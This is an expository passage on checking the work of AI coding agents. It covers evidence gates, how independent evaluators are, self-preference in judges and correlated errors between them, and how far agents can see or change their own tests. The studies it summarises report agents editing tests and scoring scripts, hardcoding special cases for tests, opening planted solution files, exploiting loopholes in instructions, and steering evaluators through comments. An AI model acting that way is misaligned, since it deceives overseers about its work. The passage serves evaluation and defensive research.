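Checking the final state would expose every false success in Advani's data, because the benchmark used that check to identify failures. It would miss an agent that reached the correct state by breaking the rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls corrupt success. For example, an airline agent might change a booking correctly but skip a required authorisation, or tell the customer about a policy that does not exist.

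They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A run passed their stricter check only if it succeeded on the benchmark and also met six conditions. The agent had to:

- follow the policy
- describe the policy accurately
- do what it said it had done
- report data correctly
- respect the customer's wishes
- answer the customer's questions

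Depending on the model and domain, between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed at least one condition. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79 to 58 percent and Kimi's from 61 to 27. Mistral's fell from 68 to 16, so it dropped from second place to last.

GPT-5 judged the six conditions, although it was also one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. The judge therefore seldom raised false alarms in those runs, but this review does not measure how many violations the judge missed. The strict check also disqualifies a run for any violation, whether a misquoted rule or an unauthorised refund.

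The final state is good evidence that the task is done, but it shows almost nothing about how the worker did it. If the shop's worker copied real customers' orders into a public test file while repairing the discount code, the program would still charge the right prices and pass all forty tests. To catch this, the owner needs a record of the worker's actions, including the files it wrote and the commands it ran. The transcript contains that record, so it can be the best available evidence of the worker's conduct, even though it is poor evidence of a database's state. This holds only if the surrounding software recorded the actions, rather than the worker describing them.

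### Proof-or-Stop

A loop can build these requirements into the way work changes status. Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, describe a system for coding agents in which "reviewed", "tested" and "done" remain claims until suitable evidence supports them. By "proof" they mean evidence that the gate accepts under stated assumptions about what to trust, not a demonstration that the program is correct. Work passes through planning, execution, review and reflection before it is done. In the shop's loop, the gate for "tested" would operate as follows:

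1. The worker reports that it has tested the program. The system treats the report as a claim and leaves the status as it was.
2. The gate looks for the evidence that this status requires, here the results of the forty tests.
3. It checks that the results are fresh and that they belong to the current source code. If the worker has edited a file since the run, they do not count.
4. It checks the results mechanically, without relying on the worker's account of them.
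5. If everything holds, the status changes to "tested". Otherwise the loop repairs the work, settles openly for a lesser result, or stops.

Huang and colleagues tested the gate in an ablation of 9,240 runs, removing parts of the system to find out which ones matter. They mainly measured how often a loop carried forward work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. They counted these bad acceptances among 1,800 runs per policy, each with an injected problem.

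| Policy | Bad acceptances in 1,800 cells | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop with a set compute budget | 31 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a reviewer whose findings are advice | 14 | 0.8% |
| Loop that enforces the review as a gate | 2 | 0.1% |

In the preregistered comparison, the plain loop and the gated one differed by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.5. The comparison between the two loops with a reviewer (14 versus 2) is more informative about design, because they used nearly the same number of tokens, according to the Proof-or-Stop project's page. It suggests that a review helps much more when the loop cannot proceed without passing it.

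The interval does not cover that second comparison. Treating every cell as independent gives a rough range of 0.2 to 1.1 points for the difference, but the cells come from only 24 tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge as limitations that they used a single model family and that their evidence from everyday use comes from their own project. In August 2026, the project's page still listed the code as being prepared for release.

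These counts cover false acceptances, which a gate could avoid entirely by rejecting everything. The system in *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing that. It ties every report to a particular task, version and worker, and rejects anything that does not match. Agents had 30 minutes for each of 20 repair tasks from real software projects. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20, an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and the agent under LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. None of the 19 LoopSkill runs got through the whole procedure, so the system did not formally complete even the seven correct repairs.

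The gate mostly stopped runs over reporting and setup errors. In eight of the 19 runs, the report did not match the system's own record of the changes or broke its format, and six failed while setting up the task and its identifiers. The models had to fill in codes and file fingerprints that ordinary software could have supplied, and the researchers now recommend using software for this. They had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so the success rates are only exploratory, though the complete failure to finish is harder to dismiss. An evidence gate can strictly require a record to match the program and still leave the matching to software, so that a correct repair does not fail because a model copied the wrong code.

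### A genuine receipt for an irrelevant test

Suppose the shop adopts such a gate and it works as intended. The script runs the forty tests after the worker's last edit, on the exact program the shop will use, and files a receipt that nobody has altered. The program still charges the wrong price for orders with two discount codes, because no test includes such an order. The receipt supports the claim that the program passes forty tests, but it provides little evidence about how the program handles orders those tests leave out.

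In Pang and colleagues' formula, this problem is in E_req, the list of claims that need evidence. The gate can check mechanically that each claim has a matching record, but not that the list and the tests behind each claim cover what the owner wants. Someone has to decide that beforehand, and a stricter gate does not improve the decision. A reviewer can sometimes notice what is missing. The Proof-or-Stop project reports that, in the closely examined part of its own development work, independent review surfaced 93 percent of the findings while the author's own tests were passing.

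Well-chosen tests can also lose their relevance later. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes stale gates from hollow ones. A stale gate relies on outdated reference data and starts to reject good work, so somebody complains. A hollow gate still runs, but the code around it has changed so that it no longer constrains anything. For example, the shop's worker might move the price calculation into a new file and leave the old one in place. If the forty tests still call the old file, they will pass after every edit, with a fresh and correctly labelled receipt each time, whatever prices the new file calculates, so no failure will alert the owner. *Bounded Loops* predicts that gates will become hollow more often than stale, and proposes to test this by replaying the same set of work against a gate as the code around it changes.

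## When an evaluator is independent

A reviewer is more likely to notice gaps like these in the shop's tests if it does not share the worker's blind spots. Developers call such a reviewer independent, and they use the word in four senses:

- Another session: the evaluator starts without the worker's conversation.
- Another model: a different model, or no model at all, does the judging.
- Another source of information: the evaluator has facts about the result beyond what the worker wrote, such as the output of a fresh test run.
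- Another authority over acceptance: the worker cannot end the loop or keep a change against the evaluator's verdict.

An evaluator can have some of these and lack the others.

| Arrangement in the shop | Another session | Another model | Other information | Other authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new session of the worker's model reads the program and comments | Yes | No | No | No |
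| Another company's model reads the transcript and comments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The worker derives a new test from the pricing rules and runs it | No | No | Yes | No |
| The loop ends only when a new session of the worker's model, reading the transcript, approves | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A script runs the forty tests and restarts the worker if any fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The script is independent in every sense, but it still accepts a program that gets double discounts wrong. If the worker also wrote the tests, the script is less independent than it looks, because any misreading of the pricing rules by the worker would be in both the program and the tests.

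*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a prompt for agents that test their own work. After the agent submits a repair, the prompt tells it to assume the repair is wrong, restate the requirement, work out the expected results from it alone, and write a throwaway script to compare them with what the program does. The prompt also warns against taking the expected results from the program's current output, because any program would then look right.

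### What a fresh session changes

The simplest way to separate an evaluator from the worker is to open a new session of the same model. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) generated with Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each item once in the original session, twice in the original session, or in a new session that received only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of error reports that were correct.

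The new session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session and 21.7 percent for a repeated review there. Only the advantage over the repeated review was statistically clear. In the first version of the paper, Song also claimed an advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs. The revised analysis also excludes one run whose records Song could not verify.

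The experiment therefore supports using a new session over asking the worker for a repeat review, but it doesn't show that a new session beats a single review by the worker. In every condition, the reviewers found fewer than 30 percent of the planted errors. This figure may be slightly low, because an automatic rule matched their reports to the errors by location and keywords, and could have missed a correct report in unusual wording.

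### Judges that favour their own output

Models acting as judges tend to rate their own output too highly, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the ranks other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

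Judges in that study also favoured answers from their own model family, about as much as they favoured their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same bias among related models that judge images as well as text. This matters for Claude Code's `/goal` command because its default evaluator, according to VentureBeat, is Haiku, which belongs to the same model family as the worker. These studies did not measure whether the bias carries over from ranking answers to deciding whether a goal has been met.

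Explicit criteria do not stop a model from favouring its own answers when it acts as a judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges that scored answers against a list of criteria still showed this bias, including on coding tasks. It was strongest for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

An experiment closer to an agent loop, however, found no clear self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered four models corrections to their own drafts that a program had verified as improvements. The models accepted these corrections about as readily as a model that had not written the draft. The rates differed by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval that included zero, though the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. Self-preference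 may be weaker when a model considers a specific correction than when it grades a whole answer. Verifiability alone cannot explain the difference, since programs can also check code.

### Two evaluators with the same blind spot

Suppose the owner requires two evaluators to approve each repair, and each accepts 10 percent of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of wrong programs (10 percent of 10 percent) will pass both.

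Write p for each evaluator's false acceptance rate and ρ for the correlation between their errors on wrong programs. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's error says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always err together. Then

P(both accept a wrong program) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both evaluators accept a wrong program is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Once one evaluator has accepted a wrong program, the other accepts it 55 percent of the time, so adding the second evaluator removes 45 percent of the false acceptances. An independent one would remove 90 percent. In the shop, both reviewers could accept the same wrong program because neither thinks of orders with two discount codes.

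Correlated errors also mean that a double check wrongly rejects fewer correct programs. If each evaluator rejects 10 percent of correct programs, requiring both to approve rejects 19 percent of them when the errors are independent and 14.5 percent when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 between evaluators' errors is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors were wrong choices between two answers rather than false acceptances of programs, so the correlation for code reviewers could be higher or lower.

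Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the formula treats the nine as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. Some of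 the shared errors may therefore come from a shared convention about what "follows" means.

Using an evaluator from a different company helps less than we might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found the effect of accuracy, but not the effect of developer. In their study, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The two studies used different tasks and generations of models, so it is unclear whether the developer has stopped mattering.

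Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a reviewer that makes different mistakes is of limited use if it makes too many. A majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for just the three leading models from different companies. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, and could not determine why.

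A different model can still find errors that the worker's model misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 pieces with planted errors. Two reviews by the original model, each in a new session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

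Researchers face the same problem when models grade their experiments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used two Claude 5.5 models to classify code reviews written by Claude 5.5 models, and acknowledges that their agreement shows consistency, not accuracy.

### Acceptance by report, by judge and by measurement

Having more evaluators read the same text may add little if they all lack the same fact. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tried to isolate the effect of what the evaluator can see. Their agent edited the signup pages of a web application to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle it proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system undid rejected ones.

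The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, but the researchers used three ways of accepting a change:

- The agent's report. The system accepted any change the agent had made and justified.
- A stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts, but not the number of signups. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could put visitors off.
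- The measured outcome. The system accepted a change only if signups rose.

Each arrangement had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 18 proposed changes. The pages started at an average of 33.3 signups, which the researchers call conversions. The counts of changes below are calculated from the rates they report.

| What decides | Changes accepted | Regressions among them | Real improvements rejected | Best conversions reached | Final conversions |
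| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured outcome | 8 of 18 | 0%, by definition | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One run under self-report shows how the losses arose. The agent removed two signup steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which raised conversions from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email field on the landing page and a testimonial, expecting each to help, but conversions fell to 91.

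The stronger judge accepted four of the ten regressions, while self-report accepted all ten, and the pages ended in a better state with the judge. Park and Choi nevertheless conclude that the judge failed to close the gap and that its rate of mistaken acceptances was effectively the same as self-report's. That is roughly true if the rate means the share of accepted changes that were regressions (44 percent for the judge and 56 percent for self-report). It is uncertain whether the judge could tell good changes from bad. It accepted nine of the 18 changes, including five of the eight improvements, and a random choice of nine would include at least five improvements about one time in three (calculated from these counts).

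The judge's explanations fit the claim that it lacked information rather than intelligence. It approved a redesigned header and list of benefits as a clean change, but conversions fell by 23. It could detect that the page had grown but not how visitors would react. It also rejected two rewrites, citing possible broken links, though both raised conversions, by 15 and 16.

In a follow-up control task, the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, the signup had to take exactly three steps, and the text had to be 40 to 80 words long. The same judge made no errors on this task. The agent's report was unreliable again, and half of the changes accepted based on it achieved nothing.

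In another variant, the agent learned only whether its change had passed the measurement, not the numbers. Final conversions averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from blocking regressions rather than from giving the agent better information. But with only three runs of each variant, a moderate effect of seeing the numbers could easily have gone unnoticed.

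### How far the experiment reaches

The main comparison is also small in scale. It used only one agent model. Individual runs under the measured outcome ended with between 92 and 130 conversions, so the exact differences between the final averages mean little.

The public was also a formula, which computed conversions from whether the page had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The researchers chose the weights, and with other weights the customer testimonial might have helped. They defend the design by citing published experiments on real websites, where most of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. They claim only the direction of the gap, not its size.

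The zero in the table would not hold outside the simulation, where the formula responds immediately and without noise. Real signups fluctuate, so a rule that accepts any increase would sometimes accept a bad change after a lucky day.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mistaken acceptance after registering it. The registered definition counted only accepted changes that had no effect on conversions. All the mistakes in the main task lowered conversions, so under that definition all three arrangements have a rate of zero. The new definition, which also counts harmful changes, is more sensible, and the researchers report both. They also never completed the formal freeze of their registration.

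An evaluator with the best information about signups can still enforce the wrong goal. When the agent removed email verification, conversions rose by 7, and the measurement counted this as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. A business owner might well agree, in which case one of the judge's three "wrong" rejections was correct.

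### A judge that caught the cheats

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) reached a much more favourable verdict on model judges. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests. To detect reward hacking, they used a model judge that read each problem and the submitted program. They also ran held-out tests, checked for edits to the test files, and read the flagged submissions themselves.

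On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. Held-out tests added little. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or did not handle an unusual input. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and held-out test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

The evidence for comparing judges is thin, because it rests on 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour among 308 submissions. The researchers read only a sample of the unflagged submissions, so they may have missed cases that every method missed. They also expect judges to do worse on larger programs, and cite *ImpossibleBench*, which found this.

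Park and Choi read *EvilGenie* as support for their own view. A program that contains the answers to particular tests gives itself away to anyone who reads it, whereas no amount of reading shows how visitors will respond to a page. This removes most of the apparent conflict, and two further differences remove more of it:

- The judge in *EvilGenie* decided whether a program was an honest attempt, not whether it worked. Between 21 and 37 percent of the submissions on problems with sound tests, depending on the agent, were honest and wrong. A judge that labels them honest is correct, but a loop that accepts them on that ground has made a false acceptance.
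- Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets tended to have the same gaps. SpecBench's held-out tests, which combined features, exposed many failures. Held-out tests help when they add information, not merely because the worker hasn't seen them.

Park and Choi say that the judge's failure disappears once the transcript contains the facts that determine success, but Advani's judges remained close to guessing even when they had the full task specification, including the expected actions. This may be because counting five features of a short page is much easier than comparing a long conversation with a list of actions, and because Advani used older models. So a judge needs the relevant facts in a form it can use, and having them somewhere in its input may not be enough.

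*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supports this for code. Six models were asked to decide whether repairs by coding agents had solved the reported problem. When given organised but unchecked evidence, the models caught more bad repairs but also rejected more good ones. With results from the official tests, five of the six caught more bad repairs and rejected fewer good ones, and two models classified all 122 cases correctly. Larger models were not consistently better. The official tests nearly give away the answer, so the researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what evidence can achieve, yet four models still made mistakes.

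Extra information can also mislead a verifier. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), separate verifiers blocked most programs that had gamed a flawed evaluator. Most of the verifiers accepted more of these programs when told that the evaluator had passed them. The worker had obtained those passes by deceiving the evaluator, so reporting them brought the deception into the verifiers' input.

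### Letting the worker decide

It can be reasonable to let a capable worker decide when it has finished. The worker can run the tests, open the files and try an unusual order, while a second model that reads only the transcript cannot. A smaller evaluator may also understand the task less well. Song's single review in the original session did about as well as one in a new session and found slightly more of the planted errors. OpenAI leaves the decision to the model by default, though VentureBeat notes that users can add their own evaluators.

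Park and Choi's poor result for self-report does not refute this case, because their system accepted any change that came with a justification, and the agent had no way to measure signups before giving one. An agent that had the signup figures and audited its work against evidence, as Codex's `/goal` command requires, could have rejected its own bad changes.

The evidence against self-judgement is stronger for workers that game their checks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, every coding agent tested gamed the evaluator less when asked whether its program solved the problem or bypassed the evaluator, but most still produced confirmed cheats. Sean Brownell of Sprinklr told VentureBeat that "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework". He thinks a separate judge works best for jobs with a verifiable end state, such as migrations and fixing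 broken test suites, and would leave design questions to a person.

The two positions differ mainly on what should happen if the worker's review is wrong or dishonest, and less on how good the review is. A good worker can gather most of the evidence and still leave the final decision to something else. In the shop, the worker could write new tests and explain what they cover, while a script it cannot overrule runs them and determines whether the work passes.

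### Separating the worker from the evaluator

Separating the worker from the evaluator is a common design pattern, and its value depends heavily on whether the evaluator has the authority to block changes. In an early version of Park and Choi's system, rejected changes stayed live, and the three arrangements could not be told apart by their final conversions, even though the evaluators' verdicts differed. The Proof-or-Stop comparison between advisory and binding reviews also suggests that this authority matters.

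When an evaluator has the final say, its mistakes are binding too. On the signup pages, a judge with the final say would have blocked two good rewrites, and following the measurement would have meant removing email verification. An owner therefore has more reason to give the final say to an evaluator that can observe the result than to one that has only read about it. Using a different model or session for the evaluation also helps, mainly by finding problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

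Guo and colleagues evaluate a way to turn such findings into evidence when no official tests exist. Their system generates new tests for the reported problem and keeps those that fail on the unrepaired program. It also checks, without running the program, for errors the repair introduced. A model reviewer judges only the cases these steps leave unresolved, and most of the false rejections came from those cases.

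A reviewer from another company could read the shop's pricing rules, notice that customers may combine two codes, and write a test for such an order. If the original program fails the test, the failure shows at least that the program differs from the reviewer's reading of the rules. Someone who knows the shop's policy should confirm the expected price, because the reviewer may have misread the rules too. After that, the test can join the other forty, and the script will reject any repair that gets double discounts wrong, whichever model wrote it.

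## What the agent can see and change of its evaluator

The script can enforce the new test only if the worker cannot bypass it. Most software projects keep their tests in the same folder as the program, so a worker with permission to repair the shop's program can probably also read the tests, edit them, and run them any number of times, and each kind of access exposes the evaluator in a different way.

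| Exposure | What it allows in the shop | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the check | The worker sees the price that a test expects for one order and writes an exception for that order | Held-out tests |
| Changing the check or its inputs | The worker alters the expected price, or the file where the test runner records its results | Separate permissions and a rebuild from source |
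| Querying the check | The worker submits one program after another and learns each time whether it passed | Limits on the number and detail of verdicts |

An agent that can read its tests can use them to understand the task or to cheat. The expected price in a failing test can show the agent that a shop subtracts discounts before adding tax. But the agent can also use that price to write a special case that passes the test without fixing the calculation. Held-out tests protect against this because a special case for one order doesn't help with orders the agent hasn't seen. The agent may also find the answer outside the tests, for example in a later version of the program where somebody has already fixed the bug.

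A worker can change the verdict without editing the tests. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a coding agent may be able to reach the tools and files that the tests rely on, or the reports of their results. If the evaluator is a model, its inputs include the worker's text, so a comment in the program addressed to the evaluator might affect its verdict. The owner can deny the worker write access to every file involved in grading. The evaluator should also rebuild the program from the worker's source code, because a ready-built program may not match that source.

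An agent can learn about its evaluator without access to the evaluator's files, by submitting work and reading the verdicts. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) compares several levels of feedback from hidden tests, including no feedback, only whether each submission passed, and detailed results. Each verdict reveals a little about the tests, so an agent with enough attempts can fit its program to tests it has never read.

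### Protecting the score and the data separately

Protecting an evaluator from one kind of exposure can leave it open to another. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: judging credit risk, recognising images and classifying sentence sentiment. The agents edited the training code, and a script in the same workspace computed the score. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by editing that script or training on the test data.

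The researchers first used a scripted attacker that tried both, in 120 runs for each arrangement and model. The results were the same for the two models.

| Arrangement | Attacks on the score that succeeded | Attempts to use the test data that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| A clean copy of the scoring code, outside the workspace, computes the score | 0% | 100% |
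| Software blocks access to the test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for attacks on the score follow from the design, because editing a script cannot affect a score that comes from another copy. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that neither protection can replace the other.

Agents told only to improve the score edited the scoring code in half of their runs and never opened the test data. Using the clean copy reduced successful tampering to zero. The tested agents ran on TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, two small models from 2024, so the rate of one half is weak evidence about current agents. The rate would also be one half if one of the study's two agent designs edited the scoring code every time and the other never did.

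With the clean copy, the median run by these agents took 25 to 31 percent longer. The increase was only about 2 percent in control runs where the agent changed nothing, so most of the added time came from repeated scoring as the agents worked. The protection for the test data was also incomplete, because the software that logged file access could miss files opened by another program the agent started.

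### Hidden tests and read-only tests

*ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the written specification, allows a comparison between hiding tests and only locking them. Its larger part has 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Each task has two versions, one that changes a single expected value and one that adds a test contradicting an existing test. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with a changed value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests.

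In those runs the agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade editing them. When the researchers hid the tests, passes fell to nearly zero. An agent can hardly match a wrong expected value that it cannot see, so the drop does not mean that the models had become more honest. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs that tried to accommodate unexpected tests in general. Hiding the tests also led the agents to solve fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

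Making the tests read-only restored the agents' performance on the solvable tasks and prevented the agents from editing the tests. How much this reduces gaming depends on the model. On the contradictory tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their gaming by editing tests, so read-only access removes their main method. GPT-5 and o3 also relied heavily on methods that read-only access does not prevent, such as writing special cases for particular tests.

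The agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average success rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the rate of gaming on contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 percent. The researchers suggest that models may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

All of these models date from 2025, and the researchers recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only wherever that is feasible.

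### Answers left within reach

An agent may also come across material that its owner never meant to share. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) created such a leak on purpose. It added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of programming and command-line work. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether it had done so.

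Five models from 2026 attempted each task once under each of five prompts. One prompt was the ordinary task, and the other four added a warning. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "A vulnerability may exist" | "A leak may exist" | No solution or test files | Do not read this folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
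| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column without a warning is the hardest to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the contents as reference solutions and tests, so an agent could reasonably have thought it was free to use them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

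Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning of a vulnerability the most realistic case, because an owner can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows which shortcuts exist. With this warning, agents still opened the files in 12 to 60 percent of runs. Gemini opened them more often than it did with no warning, but there were fewer than 90 runs per prompt, so the increase could be due to chance. When the prompt prohibited using solution and test files, the other four models almost stopped opening them.

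Even an exact prohibition can leave gaps. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the planted files and then reasoned that its instructions forbade reading them but not running them. If its account had lacked permission to open the folder, it could have done neither, however the instructions were worded.

Under the vague warning, half of the runs that opened the files did so in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore seem to have found the files while exploring their surroundings, not as a last resort. Agents also opened the files more often on harder tasks, where a ready solution saves more work. *ImpossibleBench* instead found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easier. The paper suggests that an agent must still understand a difficult codebase to cheat there, whereas copying a solution takes little understanding.

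The same models behaved very differently on other benchmarks. Roth and colleagues gave four of the five, all but Gemini, 100 tasks each from *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*. The models gamed 78 to 100 percent of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and at most 2 percent of the *EvilGenie* tasks. GLM-5.2 had opened the planted files more often than the other three, but it gamed *ImpossibleBench* the least. So how a model behaves with one kind of exposure is a poor predictor of how it behaves with another.

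The *ImpossibleBench* rates are also far above the 1.7 to 21.7 percent that Ghosh measured on similar tasks with Claude 5.5 models. The two studies tested different models and may have used different prompts. In the smaller part of *ImpossibleBench*, which uses short programming problems, stricter prompt wording alone cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent.

### Why hardening the environment was not enough

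The Qwen Team (2026) tried the seemingly obvious remedy of removing leaked answers before the agent starts, and reported the results in June in *The Verification Horizon*. The team trains its Qwen models by reinforcement learning on repair tasks from real software projects. The model attempts a task, tests determine whether it earns a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A flawed check does more harm here than in an ordinary loop because it changes the model as well as selecting its results.

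The team had deleted the part of each project's history that came after the bug, since it might contain the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then searched the runs of one model, Qwen-Turbo, for behaviours that might earn a pass without honest repair work.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
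| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the program to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the repair with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| All runs | | 60.0% |

The behaviours that relied on files supplied with the task were common, but runs that included them passed less often than average. Runs that retrieved an existing solution were rare and had a pass rate 12 points above average. The Qwen Team concludes that hardening had made known leaks less useful, but the agent could still benefit from actively looking for answers. Designers can delete a known file but cannot list in advance every place an agent might search, and a stronger model may find places that a weaker one missed.

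These associations are weak and do not show causation. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the strongest positive correlation with passing was 0.054 and the strongest negative was −0.113. Agents may tamper with tests mainly when they cannot solve a task, so attempts that involve tampering would have a low pass rate even if tampering sometimes worked.

The team responded by monitoring the agent during training. The monitor recorded the agent's commands, its network use, and the files it opened and edited, and compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. A match reduced the reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent read a sample of recent runs, and the team added any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

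The Qwen Team then used three versions of SWE-bench to compare models trained with and without the monitor. The averages follow, with the last row calculated from the other two.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed, with a shortcut that the monitor flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with nothing flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

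The model trained without the monitor had a higher total on all three benchmarks, so someone who looked only at the tests would have preferred it. But more than a third of its passes involved a flagged shortcut.

The fall from 28.57 to 0.56 percent probably overstates the improvement, because the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts in training and to detect them in the results. A model trained this way might learn shortcuts that the monitor does not detect, and these would appear in the table as honest passes. Updating the list of patterns makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

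The paper's introduction attributes the fall to both the monitor and a quality judge, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor. The quality judge is an agent that filters out training tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that do not match the instructions. In a separate experiment, training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

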